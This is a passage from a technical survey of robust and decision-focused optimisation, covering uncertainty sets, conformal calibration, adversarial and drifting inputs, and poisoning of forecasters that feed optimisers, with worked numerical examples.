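The largest shift an attacker can cause in the forecast without detection is √t times the standard deviation of the shift that ordinary errors cause. With 100 features and normally distributed errors, an alarm that goes off by mistake on 1% of days has a threshold t of about 136, so the attacker can shift the forecast by almost 12 standard deviations. If the operator could compute a second forecast from the backup readings and compare the two, an alarm with the same false alarm rate would catch any shift above 2.6 standard deviations.

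### Why a norm ball is only a stand-in

Most research on adversarial training replaces the threat model with a norm ball, which limits the overall size of the perturbation δ to ε. The ball is convenient because projected gradient descent can easily project onto it, and because a common limit lets researchers compare methods. In image classification, a small ε also has a rough practical meaning because people don't notice tiny changes to pixels, but this meaning doesn't carry over to a temperature feed, which people don't look at in the same way.

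For the forecaster with five stations, a designer might allow every feature to move by up to 0.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviations are 5 degrees for temperature, 50 MW for the previous day's demand and 0.45 for the weekend marker, the worst shift in the forecast is about 10 MW. That is close to the real attacker's 12 MW, but this set excludes the real attack because it allows each temperature to move by only half a degree. It also includes changes to the operator's own meters and fractional values of the weekend marker, such as 0.045. Training against this set would shrink the weight on the previous day's demand, which would reduce accuracy without hindering the attacker.

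A designer who knows which features are vulnerable can go further and stop using them. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting computer network attacks, proposes a score that the attacker's changes cannot affect, instead of a bound on their effect. Similarly, a demand forecaster could drop every temperature that comes from an outside source. This would fully protect it against false temperatures, but it would also miss real cold spells.

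### Box, ellipsoid and budget sets

For natural variation the set usually contains values of the parameters themselves. Three shapes are common because an optimiser can handle them efficiently. If a plan z has the linear cost yᵀz and the forecast is ŷ, each shape adds a different safety margin to the forecast cost:

- **Box.** Each parameter may be off by up to rⱼ, independently of the others. The margin is Σⱼ rⱼ|zⱼ|.
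- **Ellipsoid.** The errors satisfy (y − ŷ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − ŷ) ≤ q, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The margin is √q · √(zᵀΣz).
- **Budget set.** Each parameter may be off by up to rⱼ, but the errors, each as a fraction of its rⱼ, may add up to at most Γ. If Γ is a whole number, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of rⱼ|zⱼ|.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the budget set in 2004, and the robust-optimisation loss of Schutte and colleagues uses a version of it.

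For example, a plan might buy one unit of each of 25 materials. Each material has a forecast cost of 100, and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5. The forecast total is therefore 2,500, with a standard deviation of 25.

| Set | Margin added to the total | Share of outcomes inside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Box, each cost within 15.4 of its forecast | 385 | 95% |
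| Ellipsoid | 153 | 95% |
| Budget set with the same limits and Γ = 5 | 77 | 6% |

The total exceeds its forecast by more than 41 on 5% of days, and by more than 77 on 0.1%. The box margin is so large because it assumes that all 25 materials reach their highest cost together. The budget set contains very few outcomes but still gives ample protection, because only the total matters to the planner and errors in opposite directions cancel. Wang, Van Parys and Stellato (2026) note in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* that a set containing most outcomes is sufficient for reliable decisions but often unnecessary.

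The saving depends on the errors being independent. If all the costs rose and fell together, the total would have a standard deviation of 125, and a margin of 77 would be too small on 27% of days.

### How wide a range to guard against

The size of the set matters as much as its shape, as an example with a single product shows. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Each missing unit costs 4 and each surplus unit costs 1. The order with the lowest expected cost is the 80th percentile of demand, or 108.4 units, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Its expected cost is about 14.0.

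A worst-case planner instead picks a range from L to U and chooses the order q that makes the two extremes equally expensive:

4(U − q) = q − L, so q = (4U + L)/5

| Range | Share of days inside it | Order | Expected cost | Highest cost within the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (order the mean) | – | 100 | 19.9 | – |
| 86 to 114 | 84% | 108.4 | 14.0 | 22 |
| 80 to 120 | 95% | 112 | 14.8 | 32 |
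| 70 to 130 | 99.7% | 118 | 18.7 | 48 |

The range from 80 to 120 is a reasonable choice. On average it costs 0.8 a day more than the best order, and if demand reaches 120 the cost is 32 instead of 46. The range from 70 to 130 is too large for a planner who trusts the distribution. It gives up almost all the benefit of hedging to prepare for demand above 120, which occurs on 2.3% of days. With a range of 67 to 133, the expected cost is 20.2, which is higher than the cost of ignoring the uncertainty and ordering the mean.

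The larger ranges look better if the planner has misjudged the spread. If the true standard deviation is 20, the expected cost is 30.8 for an order of 108.4, 28.9 for 112 and 28.0 for 118, which is almost the lowest possible. A wide set is also appropriate if an attacker can choose the demand after seeing the order, because the expected cost then has little meaning.

The best range in this example contains 84% of days, but that percentage depends on the relative cost of missing and surplus units. If a missing unit cost nine times as much as a surplus one, the best range would contain 89% of days. If the two cost the same, every range centred on 100 would lead to an order of 100, so the width would not matter. The usual choices of 90% or 95% are conventions, and a planner who wants the lowest average cost should test several levels.

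### Calibrating a set on past data

Planners rarely know the distribution, so they estimate the range from records. A simple method is to include every past outcome. Gamboa, Street and colleagues (2025) refine this idea in *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization*, a paper on scheduling energy and reserves. Their set contains weighted averages of past outcomes. An average is included only if the same weights, applied to past features, give a result within a distance Γ of today's features. A small Γ limits the set to outcomes that fit today's conditions, while a large enough Γ includes every such average.

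A set that contains every past outcome keeps growing as records accumulate, so more data would make the decision worse. In the ordering example, 100 days of demand would span about 75 to 125 on average, and 1,000 days about 68 to 132.

Conformal prediction avoids this by fixing the share of outcomes that the set should contain. The usual version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

1. Train the forecaster f on some of the data and set aside M other examples for calibration.
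2. For each calibration example, compute a score that measures the forecast error, such as sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
3. Choose the error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let q be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new x, the set contains every value of y whose score is at most q. With the score above, this is the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration days and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new day comes from the same process as the calibration days, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it falls in the first 90 with a probability of 90%. In general, and provided that no two scores are equal,

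1 − α ≤ P(y is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(M + 1)

Statisticians call this probability coverage. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any forecaster, although a poor forecaster has large errors and therefore a wide range. The data only have to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration days and the new day is equally probable. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration days, and the true coverage for a particular set of 99 days typically differs from it by about three percentage points.

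The score also determines the shape of the set. Sun, Liu and Li (2023), in *Predict-then-Calibrate*, build boxes and ellipsoids whose size varies with the features. For the box, they use half of the calibration data to train a second model h that predicts how large each error is likely to be. They use the other half to find the smallest multiplier η for which the range

f(x) − η·h(x) to f(x) + η·h(x)

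contains the required share of outcomes. Because the second half determines η, the guarantee holds even if h is inaccurate. It also extends to the decision: with a probability of at least 1 − α, the actual cost is no higher than the worst-case cost that the optimiser computed.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on shortest paths across a 40-link grid. The table gives the cost that each method's route stays below with the stated probability, averaged over 500 trials.

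| Target coverage | Ellipsoid that ignores the features | Box | Ellipsoid | Actual coverage of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,447 | 1,650 | 1,690 | 56% |
| 80% | 2,535 | 1,708 | 1,774 | 76% |
| 90% | 2,598 | 1,769 | 1,843 | 88% |
| 95% | 2,646 | 1,832 | 1,905 | 93% |

Using the features reduces the cost by about 30%. The box looks slightly better than the ellipsoid, but its coverage is below the target at every level, which should not happen if the guarantee's assumptions hold.

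Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, found that using a second model to predict the size of the error can do harm when that model is noisy. They recommend improving the forecast first. On a knapsack problem, their calibrated sets gave results 23% to 98% better than sets built from similar past days or from clusters of days, and nearly as good as using the forecast without protection.

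They also derive how fast the worst-case cost rises with coverage. This rate equals the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the set widens, divided by the density of scores at the set's edge. In the ordering example, widening the range by one unit on each side raises the worst-case cost by 1.6. At 90% coverage, one more percentage point adds about 0.8. At 99%, the rate is about 5.5 per percentage point because few scores lie near the edge.

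Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023) give a more general bound in *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*. When the true parameters are inside the set, the worst-case cost exceeds the best achievable cost by at most L times the set's diameter, where L is the most the cost can change per unit change in the parameters. To keep the set small, they sample several outcomes from a generative model and place a ball around each. The resulting set can have gaps, such as between the costs on a day with a storm and a day without one. But if the cost is linear in the parameters, filling those gaps would not change the worst case, because a linear function reaches its maximum at an extreme point. The benefit then comes from excluding extreme combinations that a single large ball would contain.

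### Average coverage and coverage on a given day

A 90% guarantee can hold overall but fail on some kinds of day. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 10 on ordinary days and 30 on holidays, which make up a tenth of all days. A range of 100 ± 19.3 contains 90% of outcomes overall, but 95% on ordinary days and only 48% on holidays. The order that minimises the worst-case cost over this range is 111.6. On holidays, its expected cost is 47, compared with 42 for the best holiday order.

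Conditional coverage would require the 90% rate to hold for every combination of feature values. Im, Benslimane and Grigas (2025) point out in *Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints* that planners need this stronger property if an uncertain constraint has to hold with high probability on each particular day. But no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without further assumptions about the data, since most combinations of features never occur twice.

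Planners can still calibrate separately for a few groups, such as holidays and ordinary days. A 90% range for holidays then needs at least nine past holidays, because with fewer the position in step 3 is past the end of the list. In *End-to-end Conditional Robust Optimization*, Chenreddy and Delage (2024) instead train the set to reduce both the decision's risk and a penalty for coverage that varies with the features. They report good conditional coverage in experiments, but their method does not guarantee it.

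Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for a given set of features by giving weight only to the most similar past days. The guarantee requires the distribution to change smoothly with the features, and it needs a larger safety margin because fewer days contribute.

### Sets trained for the decision

All of Sun and colleagues' calibrated sets come from models trained to describe the errors well, without regard to the decision. In *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to produce sets that lower the cost of the decision. They split each training batch in two, use one part to compute the threshold q, solve the worst-case problem for each example in the other, and adjust the model to lower the realised cost. After training, they calibrate again on new data to restore the coverage guarantee.

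They applied this to a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours. Their most flexible set, which can approximate any convex shape, did up to 42% better than the best box calibrated after prediction and up to 209% better than the best ellipsoid. Coverage stayed close to the target for all methods. On a simpler portfolio problem with a 90% target, an ellipsoid trained for the decision earned 1.48 on average, while the same ellipsoid trained to fit the data earned 1.29. The best of the other methods earned 1.42, so most of the 0.19 gap reflects a weak baseline.

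These averages are an odd test of an uncertainty set, because the cost is linear in the uncertain prices and returns, so finding the best decision on average doesn't require a set. Part of the gain may come from training that undoes unnecessary hedging. The method also improved the worst outcomes on the battery problem, which is better evidence for it.

Wang and colleagues show that an ellipsoid based on the true mean and covariance is already the best uncertainty set when the uncertainty is normal, there is a single linear uncertain cost, the planner cares only about the worst outcomes, and the guarantee has to hold for each combination of feature values. Training the set for the decision can help only if at least one of these conditions fails.

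Having several constraints is enough to make an ordinary ellipsoid cost more than it needs to in some cases. Suppose a shop wants a 90% chance of having enough of both of its products, whose demands are independent. A safety stock of one standard deviation costs 1 for the first product and 4 for the second. An ordinary ellipsoid gives each product a safety stock of 1.63 standard deviations. Stocking 2.13 standard deviations of the first and 1.37 of the second gives the same overall reliability and lowers the cost of the safety stock by about 6.6%.

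The table shows their results on simulated data for ten stocks with limits on losses, and for a warehouse that supplies ten shops. All the sets are ellipsoids. The two sets that are trained or fitted to data use linear models and 300 training examples. A violation means the plan broke a constraint or cost more than its worst-case estimate.

| Problem | Set | Average result | Average of the worst 10% | Violations |
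|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | Fitted to the data | 7.3% gain | 10.4% loss | 11.4% |
| Portfolio | Trained for the decision | 9.0% gain | 9.4% loss | 12.3% |
| Portfolio | True mean and covariance | 7.1% gain | 10.4% loss | 10.6% |
| Inventory | Fitted to the data | 418 profit | 183 profit | 9.4% |
| Inventory | Trained for the decision | 431 profit | 251 profit | 9.7% |
| Inventory | True mean and covariance | 457 profit | 207 profit | 9.0% |

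In the portfolio problem, the trained set beats even the one based on the true mean and covariance, so better estimates alone cannot explain the gain. In the inventory problem, the trained set is better only in the worst cases. The comparison slightly favours the trained sets because it excludes cases in which the plan broke a constraint, and they have slightly more of these. Training and tuning took about six times as long for the portfolio and sixteen times as long for the inventory.

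Uncertainty sets trained for the decision can be more fragile if conditions change. When Yeh and colleagues trained on the first 80% of days and tested on the rest, coverage fell below the target for every kind of set, because the later days did not follow the earlier pattern. Ellipsoids and the most flexible sets tended to lose more coverage than boxes. Training for the decision still gave lower costs than the two-step methods.

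### Calibration when somebody alters the inputs

An attack breaks the conformal guarantee because it changes the new day's inputs but not those of the calibration days. The threshold q reflects the forecaster's errors on unaltered inputs, and the attacker chooses inputs that make the error larger. More calibration data would make the estimate of q more precise, but q would still be too low for attacked inputs.

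In the ordering example, suppose the forecast is 100 when the features are correct and the attacker can shift it by up to 10 units. The calibrated 90% range is the forecast plus or minus 16.4. If the attacker shifts the forecast by 10 in either direction, the range contains the actual demand on only 74% of days.

Robust conformal methods widen the set to allow for the attack. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such method for forecasts of a quantity. It describes two ways to widen the set, and both use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a neural network's output when its inputs may change by up to ε.

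When a forecast arrives, one version uses a verifier to find, for each possible y, the lowest score that any input within ε of the received one could produce. The set includes y if that score is at most q. The original input is one of those inputs, so the set contains every value it would have contained without the attack. The other version replaces each calibration score with the highest score an attack could cause and computes q from those, so forecasts need no verification after calibration.

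For a linear forecaster with the score |y − f(x)|, the two versions give the same result. An attack can change the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the threshold becomes

q + ε‖w‖₁

Adversarial training reduces ‖w‖₁ and therefore shrinks the robust set. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) similarly proves that when people alter their own data to influence a model, the intervals hardly need to widen if the model is already robust.

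Earlier methods added random noise to the inputs and averaged the resulting scores, which limits how much an attack can change the scores. Jeary and colleagues explain that these methods apply only to classifiers and to one type of norm ball. The first such method also had a flawed guarantee, and the corrected version often produced prediction sets containing every possible answer. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation to a single noisy copy of each input. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) keeps the sets smaller by covering only a chosen share of the perturbations. This suits faulty sensors better than attackers, who can search for the perturbations left out.

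A planner needs a different defence against an attacker who can alter the calibration records. With 99 records and α = 0.1, a planner who suspects that up to five are false can use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. In the ordering example, this widens the range from about ±16.4 to ±19.6. With ten or more false records, no finite threshold is safe.

Attackers may also want to make the set too large, an aim that *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers. They can do this by altering the features if the set's width depends on them. If the altered features double the predicted error but leave the forecast at 100, the range grows from ±16.4 to ±32.9. The worst-case order then rises from 109.9 to 119.7, and the expected cost rises from 14.1 to about 20.

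Robust sets can also be expensive. The table compares the ordinary 90% range with one widened by 10 units on each side to allow for the attack. In both cases, the planner places the worst-case order for the range.

| Range around the forecast | Coverage without attack | Coverage under attack | Expected cost without attack | Expected cost, forecast lowered by 10 | Expected cost, forecast raised by 10 |
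|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±16.4 | 90% | 74% | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| ±26.4 | 99% | 95% | 17.1 | 14.5 | 25.9 |

The wider range more than restores the coverage, but it raises the expected cost by a fifth on days without an attack. It also fails to protect the average cost against this attacker, who can raise the forecast and make the planner buy far too much. It does reduce the highest possible cost, from 66 to 42, if demand stays within its central 90% range and the attacker picks the shift.

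A planner who cares about the average cost should take the worst case over the attacker's shifts but the average over demand. This gives an order 9.8 units above the forecast, with an expected cost of at most about 20.2 whatever the attacker does. The ordinary range happens to give nearly the same order. The widened range adds six more units because using it means assuming that the most harmful attack and an extreme demand always coincide.

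## Benign errors in inputs and hostile changes to parameters

The remaining two of the four combinations of place and intent are benign errors in the features and deliberate changes to the parameters. Researchers have proposed worst-case training for errors in both places, for reasons that have less to do with intent than one might expect.

### From a feature error to a cost error

Smart Predict-then-Robustly-Optimize, the method of Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, is meant for features that are wrong by accident. Their examples include weather data that cover a region instead of the exact site of a wind farm, income statistics that are out of date when a disaster strikes, and patients' own reports of whether they take their medicine. Caunhye and colleagues use a linear forecaster ŷ = Bx, where each row of the matrix B holds the weights for one cost. An error δ in the features then changes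 the forecast to

B(x + δ) = Bx + Bδ

Suppose a haulier divides loads between two routes. Route 1 costs 2 per millimetre of rain, and route 2 costs 18 plus 1 per millimetre. If the rain gauge reads 3 mm too high, the cost forecast is too high by 6 for route 1 and by 3 for route 2, so the gap between them is wrong by 3.

To guard against every feature error of length up to λ, a planner would minimise ŷᵀz + λ‖Bᵀz‖₂. Training a forecaster for this rule is difficult because the penalty multiplies the unknown weights B by the decision z, which makes the problem non-convex. Caunhye and colleagues therefore replace Bδ with an arbitrary cost error of length up to λ. The rule becomes

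z_λ(ŷ) minimises ŷᵀz + λ‖z‖₂

which is also the hedge that Tan and colleagues start from. But the two penalties can favour different decisions. For the haulier, the first penalty is smallest when every load takes route 2, which is less sensitive to rain. The second is smallest when the loads are split evenly. The second rule also guards against cost errors that the gauge could never cause. The errors of 6 and 3 have a combined length of 6.7, and an arbitrary error of that length could change the gap between the routes by 9.5 instead of 3.

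Caunhye and colleagues argue that the replacement is accurate if B roughly preserves lengths. However, a matrix can preserve the length of every error and still change its direction, and the direction determines which route looks cheaper. In their experiment, B turns five features into 30 costs, so most of the cost errors in the set could not come from any feature error. They also recommend the set as protection against limited data, overfitting and a forecaster that is too simple. This seems to describe the method better, because the final rule does not depend on where the error entered.

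### The robust loss and its surrogate

Leaving ties aside, the robust loss compares two hedged decisions, one based on the forecast and one based on the true costs:

L = max( 0, yᵀz_λ(ŷ) − yᵀz_λ(y) )

Robust loss leaves out the cost of hedging. If two suppliers charge 100 and 90 per unit and λ is 13.7, a planner who knows both prices but hedges gives 80% of the order to the cheaper supplier and pays an average of 92 per unit. A forecaster that leads to the same split has a robust loss of zero, although its regret is 2 per unit.

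The robust loss is not convex, so Caunhye and colleagues train on an upper bound called SPrO+. In its convex form, the bound is

L⁺ = max over z { (y − ŷ)ᵀz − λ‖z‖₂ } + ŷᵀz_λ(y) + λ‖z_λ(y)‖₂ − yᵀz_λ(y)

The paper's definition takes the maximum only over the hedged decisions for ŷ, but its convex program takes the maximum over all feasible decisions. The problem with the narrower maximum is not convex in general.

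The convex version, like Tan and colleagues' RSPO+, tends to double the forecasts, because it is zero when the forecast is twice the true cost and usually positive when the forecast is correct. A given λ then provides only half the intended hedge.

### Conditions for beating the standard method

Caunhye and colleagues also look for conditions under which their surrogate loss is lower than that of SPO+. Their main result for individual examples requires λ to be at least as large as the forecast error ‖ŷ − y‖₂, and also requires

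λ ≤ ( yᵀz(y) − K‖z_λ(y)‖₂ ) / ( ‖z(y)‖₂ + ‖z_λ(y)‖₂ )

where z(y) is the ordinary best decision and K is an upper limit on ‖ŷ‖₂. These two requirements contradict each other. The best cost yᵀz(y) cannot exceed yᵀz_λ(y), which is at most ‖y‖₂‖z_λ(y)‖₂, and ‖y‖₂ is at most K + λ. The numerator is therefore at most λ‖z_λ(y)‖₂, which makes the right-hand side smaller than λ.

Another result shows that the robust method has an advantage when several ordinary decisions tie for best under the forecast, because the loss counts the worst of them, but exact ties almost never occur when forecasts vary continuously. Caunhye and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower robust loss is necessary but not sufficient for a lower actual cost, because the two methods use different benchmarks. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

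### The network-flow experiment

The task was to send ten units through a network at the lowest cost, using five features to forecast the cost of each link. Caunhye and colleagues trained on 100 clean examples and tested on 100 datasets with random errors in the features. They compared SPrO+ with SPO+ and with a method that raises each forecast cost to its own worst case before optimising. The table shows regret on the test datasets, with λ set to 10% of the largest forecast cost vector.

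| Network | SPrO+, average | SPO+, average | Worst-case forecasts, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nodes, 30 links | 10.3 | 32.5 | mostly 38 to 85 |
| 20 nodes, 60 links | 7.8 | 28.6 | 11 to 43 |

Doubling λ on the smaller network narrowed the lead, but SPrO+ still beat SPO+ on all 100 datasets. Raising each forecast to its worst case did badly on the smaller network, perhaps because this method treats the links separately. One link's cost may be highest when a feature is too high and another's when the same feature is too low, so the worst cases may not be able to occur together.

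Caunhye and colleagues attribute the large gains to the hedge in the decision rule, but their formula for test regret applies the ordinary rule, without the hedge, to every method. The hedge therefore did not directly improve the test decisions, and could only have helped by changing what the forecaster learned.

The simulation also made protection unusually easy. According to the paper's formula, each day's costs vary around the value for the average features, not the value for that day's features. The features therefore contain no information about which days are expensive, so an ideal forecaster would ignore them. A method that relied less on the features would have lower regret on contaminated data and no higher regret on clean data. Real rainfall does affect transport costs, so a haulier who ignored the gauge would spend more than necessary on days when the gauge was right.

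The errors also fell outside the uncertainty set. Each feature changed by a random amount between −1 and +5 times its own value, which tripled the features on average. Under the true weights, this changes the costs by far more than 10%.

### Ignorance of the error distribution

Caunhye and colleagues prepare for the worst case even though no attacker chooses these errors. They argue that real contamination rarely follows a known probability distribution, whereas a worst-case set requires only a bound.

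A worst-case set can lead to the wrong decision if the distribution is known. Suppose rainfall is normally distributed with a mean of 10 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the gauge's errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 mm. When the gauge reads 20 mm, the expected rainfall is only 16.4 mm, because a high reading is more likely than not to include a positive error. Route 1 then costs 32.8 on average and route 2 costs 34.4, but a haulier who trusts the gauge picks route 2, and so does one who prepares for rainfall 3 mm above the reading.

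The haulier can make the right choice without knowing the error distribution. A linear regression of past costs on past readings from the same gauge would discount unusual readings, since the training data already contain the errors. In this example, its estimate of the effect of rain would be 64% of the true effect, which is right for forecasting from the gauge but too small for forecasting from accurate measurements.

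Not knowing the distribution of errors is a stronger reason when the errors in use differ from those in the training data, as they did in the network experiment and would with a newly broken gauge. Caunhye and colleagues' own examples are less convincing, because each user could estimate the distribution at least roughly. A wind-farm developer can train on the same regional weather data that will be available later, an aid agency can compare old income statistics with their next update, and a hospital can check some patients' reports against pharmacy records.

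A planner who knows nothing about the errors also has trouble choosing λ. A planner who can justify a limit of 3 mm probably has some evidence about the gauge, and that evidence may show how often the gauge is wrong by that much.

### Label drift as a game

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, train forecasters for changes in the parameters themselves. They call such changes label drift, because machine-learning researchers call the outcomes a model learns to predict its labels. They describe it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The forecaster produces a decision, and an adversary then changes the true parameters from y to y + ε in the way that does the most harm. Written in terms of cost, robust decision-focused learning picks the θ that minimises

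(1/N) Σᵢ max { C(z(f(xᵢ; θ)), yᵢ + ε) : ‖ε‖ ≤ r }

where r limits the size of the drift. This costs less computation than training against attacks on features. The drift happens after the decision, so the search for the worst ε can keep the decision fixed instead of solving the optimisation problem again at every step.

The paper also defines a robust two-stage method, which minimises the squared distance between the forecast and the drifted parameters, but the adversary still picks the drift that harms the decision most.

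Anticipating drift helps only if some forecast other than the true value y has a better worst case. Johnson-Yu and colleagues call a problem with such a forecast defendable. Suppose that demand is 100 and an adversary can change it by up to 5. If shortage and excess carry the same penalty per unit, scheduling 100 already minimises the worst penalty. If the penalty per unit is 50 for shortage and 0.5 for excess, scheduling 100 risks a penalty of 250, while scheduling about 104.9 limits it to about 4.95.

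They prove that a problem is defendable only if it is asymmetric, meaning that some drifts of size r harm the best decision more than others. But asymmetry is not sufficient. Suppose a planner has to pick the most valuable of several items, and the adversary can take r off the value of whichever item the planner picks. This problem is asymmetric, since most drifts of size r hardly affect the chosen item. But every choice loses the same amount in the worst case, so the most valuable item is still the best choice.

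### Bounds on the damage

The regret in this game compares the decision's worst-case cost with the best cost before any drift, so even the best possible decision may have some. Johnson-Yu and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ regret of robust decision-focused learning ≤ regret of robust two-stage learning ≤ 2L‖ŷ − y‖ + Lr

where ŷ is the robust two-stage forecast and L limits how fast the cost can change with the parameters or with the decision. In the electricity example L is 50. A two-stage forecaster that predicts 100 exactly has a regret of 250, which equals the upper bound, while the robust decision-focused forecaster has a regret of 4.95.

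The middle inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, because robust decision-focused learning minimises this regret and the two-stage method minimises something else. The theory also assumes a forecaster flexible enough to predict every y exactly, which leaves out the ordinary scatter of demand. That scatter already leads standard decision-focused learning to schedule more than average demand.

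### Experiments with label drift

Johnson-Yu and colleagues tested the methods on four problems, with 30 repetitions and forecasters that could not fit the data perfectly. They classed the first two problems as asymmetric and the others as symmetric:

- **Hospital beds.** Choose how many overflow beds to provide, when a shortage is worse than an excess.
- **Top item.** Pick the most valuable resource with a linear forecaster, although the true relation is cubic.
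- **Portfolio.** Divide money between stocks, with a quadratic penalty for risk.
- **Advertising.** Choose websites so that as many users as possible click on an advertisement.

On the first two problems, standard decision-focused learning did significantly better than both two-stage methods, including the one trained for drift. On the hospital problem, it had already learned to overestimate demand. Robust training improved the decisions further when the limit on drift was large (3, 4 and 5). On the top-item problem, the reported benefit of robust training was less variation between repetitions, as expected, since picking the single best item is not defendable.

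The methods performed about equally well on the advertising problem, as the theory predicts for symmetric problems, but the robust methods did better on the portfolio problem, which Johnson-Yu and colleagues call unforeseen. Their own definition explains this result. Although the risk penalty is symmetric, the effect of drift is not. The most harmful drift lowers each stock's return in proportion to the amount invested, so a portfolio spread over more stocks has a better worst case. For example, if two stocks return 1.1 and 1.0 and the risk penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared shares, the best portfolio puts 75% in the first stock. Against drift of up to 0.5, the best portfolio puts about 55% in that stock.

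The right amount of protection depends on r. When Johnson-Yu and colleagues trained and tested with different limits, robust decision-focused learning beat robust two-stage learning in most combinations, but it did worse in some where it had been trained for drift that did not occur in testing.

The paper describes its adversary as an abstraction for nature. In its hospital example, demand for beds changes because a new variant of a virus has a different prognosis. *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes noisy labels to sparse data, biased data collection and changes between training and use. Nobody intends any of these to cause harm. Assuming the worst case is therefore again justified only by ignorance, and this justification has the same weakness. A hospital with records of several past waves could estimate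 how far demand tends to drift and train its model on the average cost over those drifts.

The method biases the forecast because the disturbance changes demand after the decision, and only a larger order of beds can protect against that change.

### Opponents who really change the costs

Later work considers real opponents. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) points out that most decision-focused methods assume nobody else observes or responds to the decision. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) study smugglers who forecast the risk on each road and take the safest route. The government knows both the true risks and the smugglers' forecaster, and can add checkpoints to a limited number of roads. For the smugglers, these checkpoints are a hostile change to the risks.

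Ordinary decision-focused learning does badly here because it only requires the forecasts to rank the routes correctly. Suppose that two routes have true costs of 10 and 14, and the forecasts are 10 and 30. The smugglers correctly take the first route, so regret is zero. If the government then adds 8 to the cost of the first route, the true costs become 18 and 14, but the forecasts become 18 and 30. The smugglers stay on the first route, although it now costs 4 more than the second. Training on prediction error would have penalised the forecast of 30, and Hartmann and Naghizadeh found that it often did better than decision-focused learning in this game.

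The remedy is to add the same checkpoints to the true and forecast costs during training and to minimise the resulting regret. One version selects checkpoints at random, and the other computes the worst case under the true costs. Both versions restored the advantage of decision-focused learning. On small networks, worst-case checkpoints were not significantly better than random ones, even though there was a real opponent. On larger networks with few checkpoints, the worst-case version can be more effective because random selection seldom picks the roads that matter.

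Random training can work against this opponent because the smugglers see the checkpoints before choosing a route, so they need forecasts that remain useful after the costs change but not a safety margin. A grid operator has to hedge in advance because a line can fail after dispatch, which is the situation Johnson-Yu and colleagues describe. The choice of training method therefore depends on who moves first as well as on intent.

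### Corrupted training data

In all of these cases, the training data could be accurate. An attacker can instead poison the training data by altering its records, which changes the forecaster's parameters θ. The forecasts can then be wrong even when every later input is correct. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression and defences against them. It used data on health care, loans and property.

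Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, extends poisoning to forecasts that feed an optimiser. The attacker can change the features of every training record slightly and wants to spoil the decision in a particular future case. Let p stand for the changes to the records, and let x, ŷ and z be the features, forecast and decision in that case. The effect of the changes on the attacker's goal A is

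∂A/∂p = ∂A/∂z · ∂z/∂ŷ · ∂ŷ/∂θ · ∂θ/∂p

The last factor has no simple formula because θ results from many training steps. Kinsey computes it by differentiating through each step. If the victim uses decision-focused learning, every training step also contains an optimisation problem, so the attacker has to differentiate through the optimiser's gradients.

Decision-focused learning is difficult to attack directly. *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, Tuck and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on matching scientific papers in which attackers allowed to make larger changes often did less damage. A larger limit allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the search must have missed better attacks. An established poisoning method for image classifiers also failed against both the two-stage and the decision-focused models.

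The difficulty of calculating a direct attack on a decision-focused model provides little security, however, because an attacker can instead use poisoned records designed for a two-stage forecaster, which also harmed decision-focused ones. In the matching experiments, the decision-focused model appeared more vulnerable to direct attack than the two-stage model. The researchers think this is probably because its decisions were better before the attack and so could worsen more.

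### Reweighting records by their effect on decisions

One defence is to give less weight to training records that seem to cause bad decisions. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) does this for linear programs, assuming the designer has a small set of clean validation records. The method uses reduced costs, which measure the change in total cost per unit of movement along an edge from the chosen corner of the feasible region. If d is the direction of the edge, the reduced cost under the forecast is ŷᵀd. The chosen corner is best as long as no reduced cost is negative.

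For each validation example v, the method finds the edge along which the decision is closest to changing. It then estimates how extra weight on training record j would affect that edge's reduced cost. For a linear forecaster trained on squared error, the estimate is

influence = −( dᵀrⱼ ) · ( xᵥᵀ S⁻¹ xⱼ )

where rⱼ is the forecast minus the recorded cost and S is the average of xxᵀ over the training records. A record therefore matters if its error lies along the edge and its features resemble those of the validation example.

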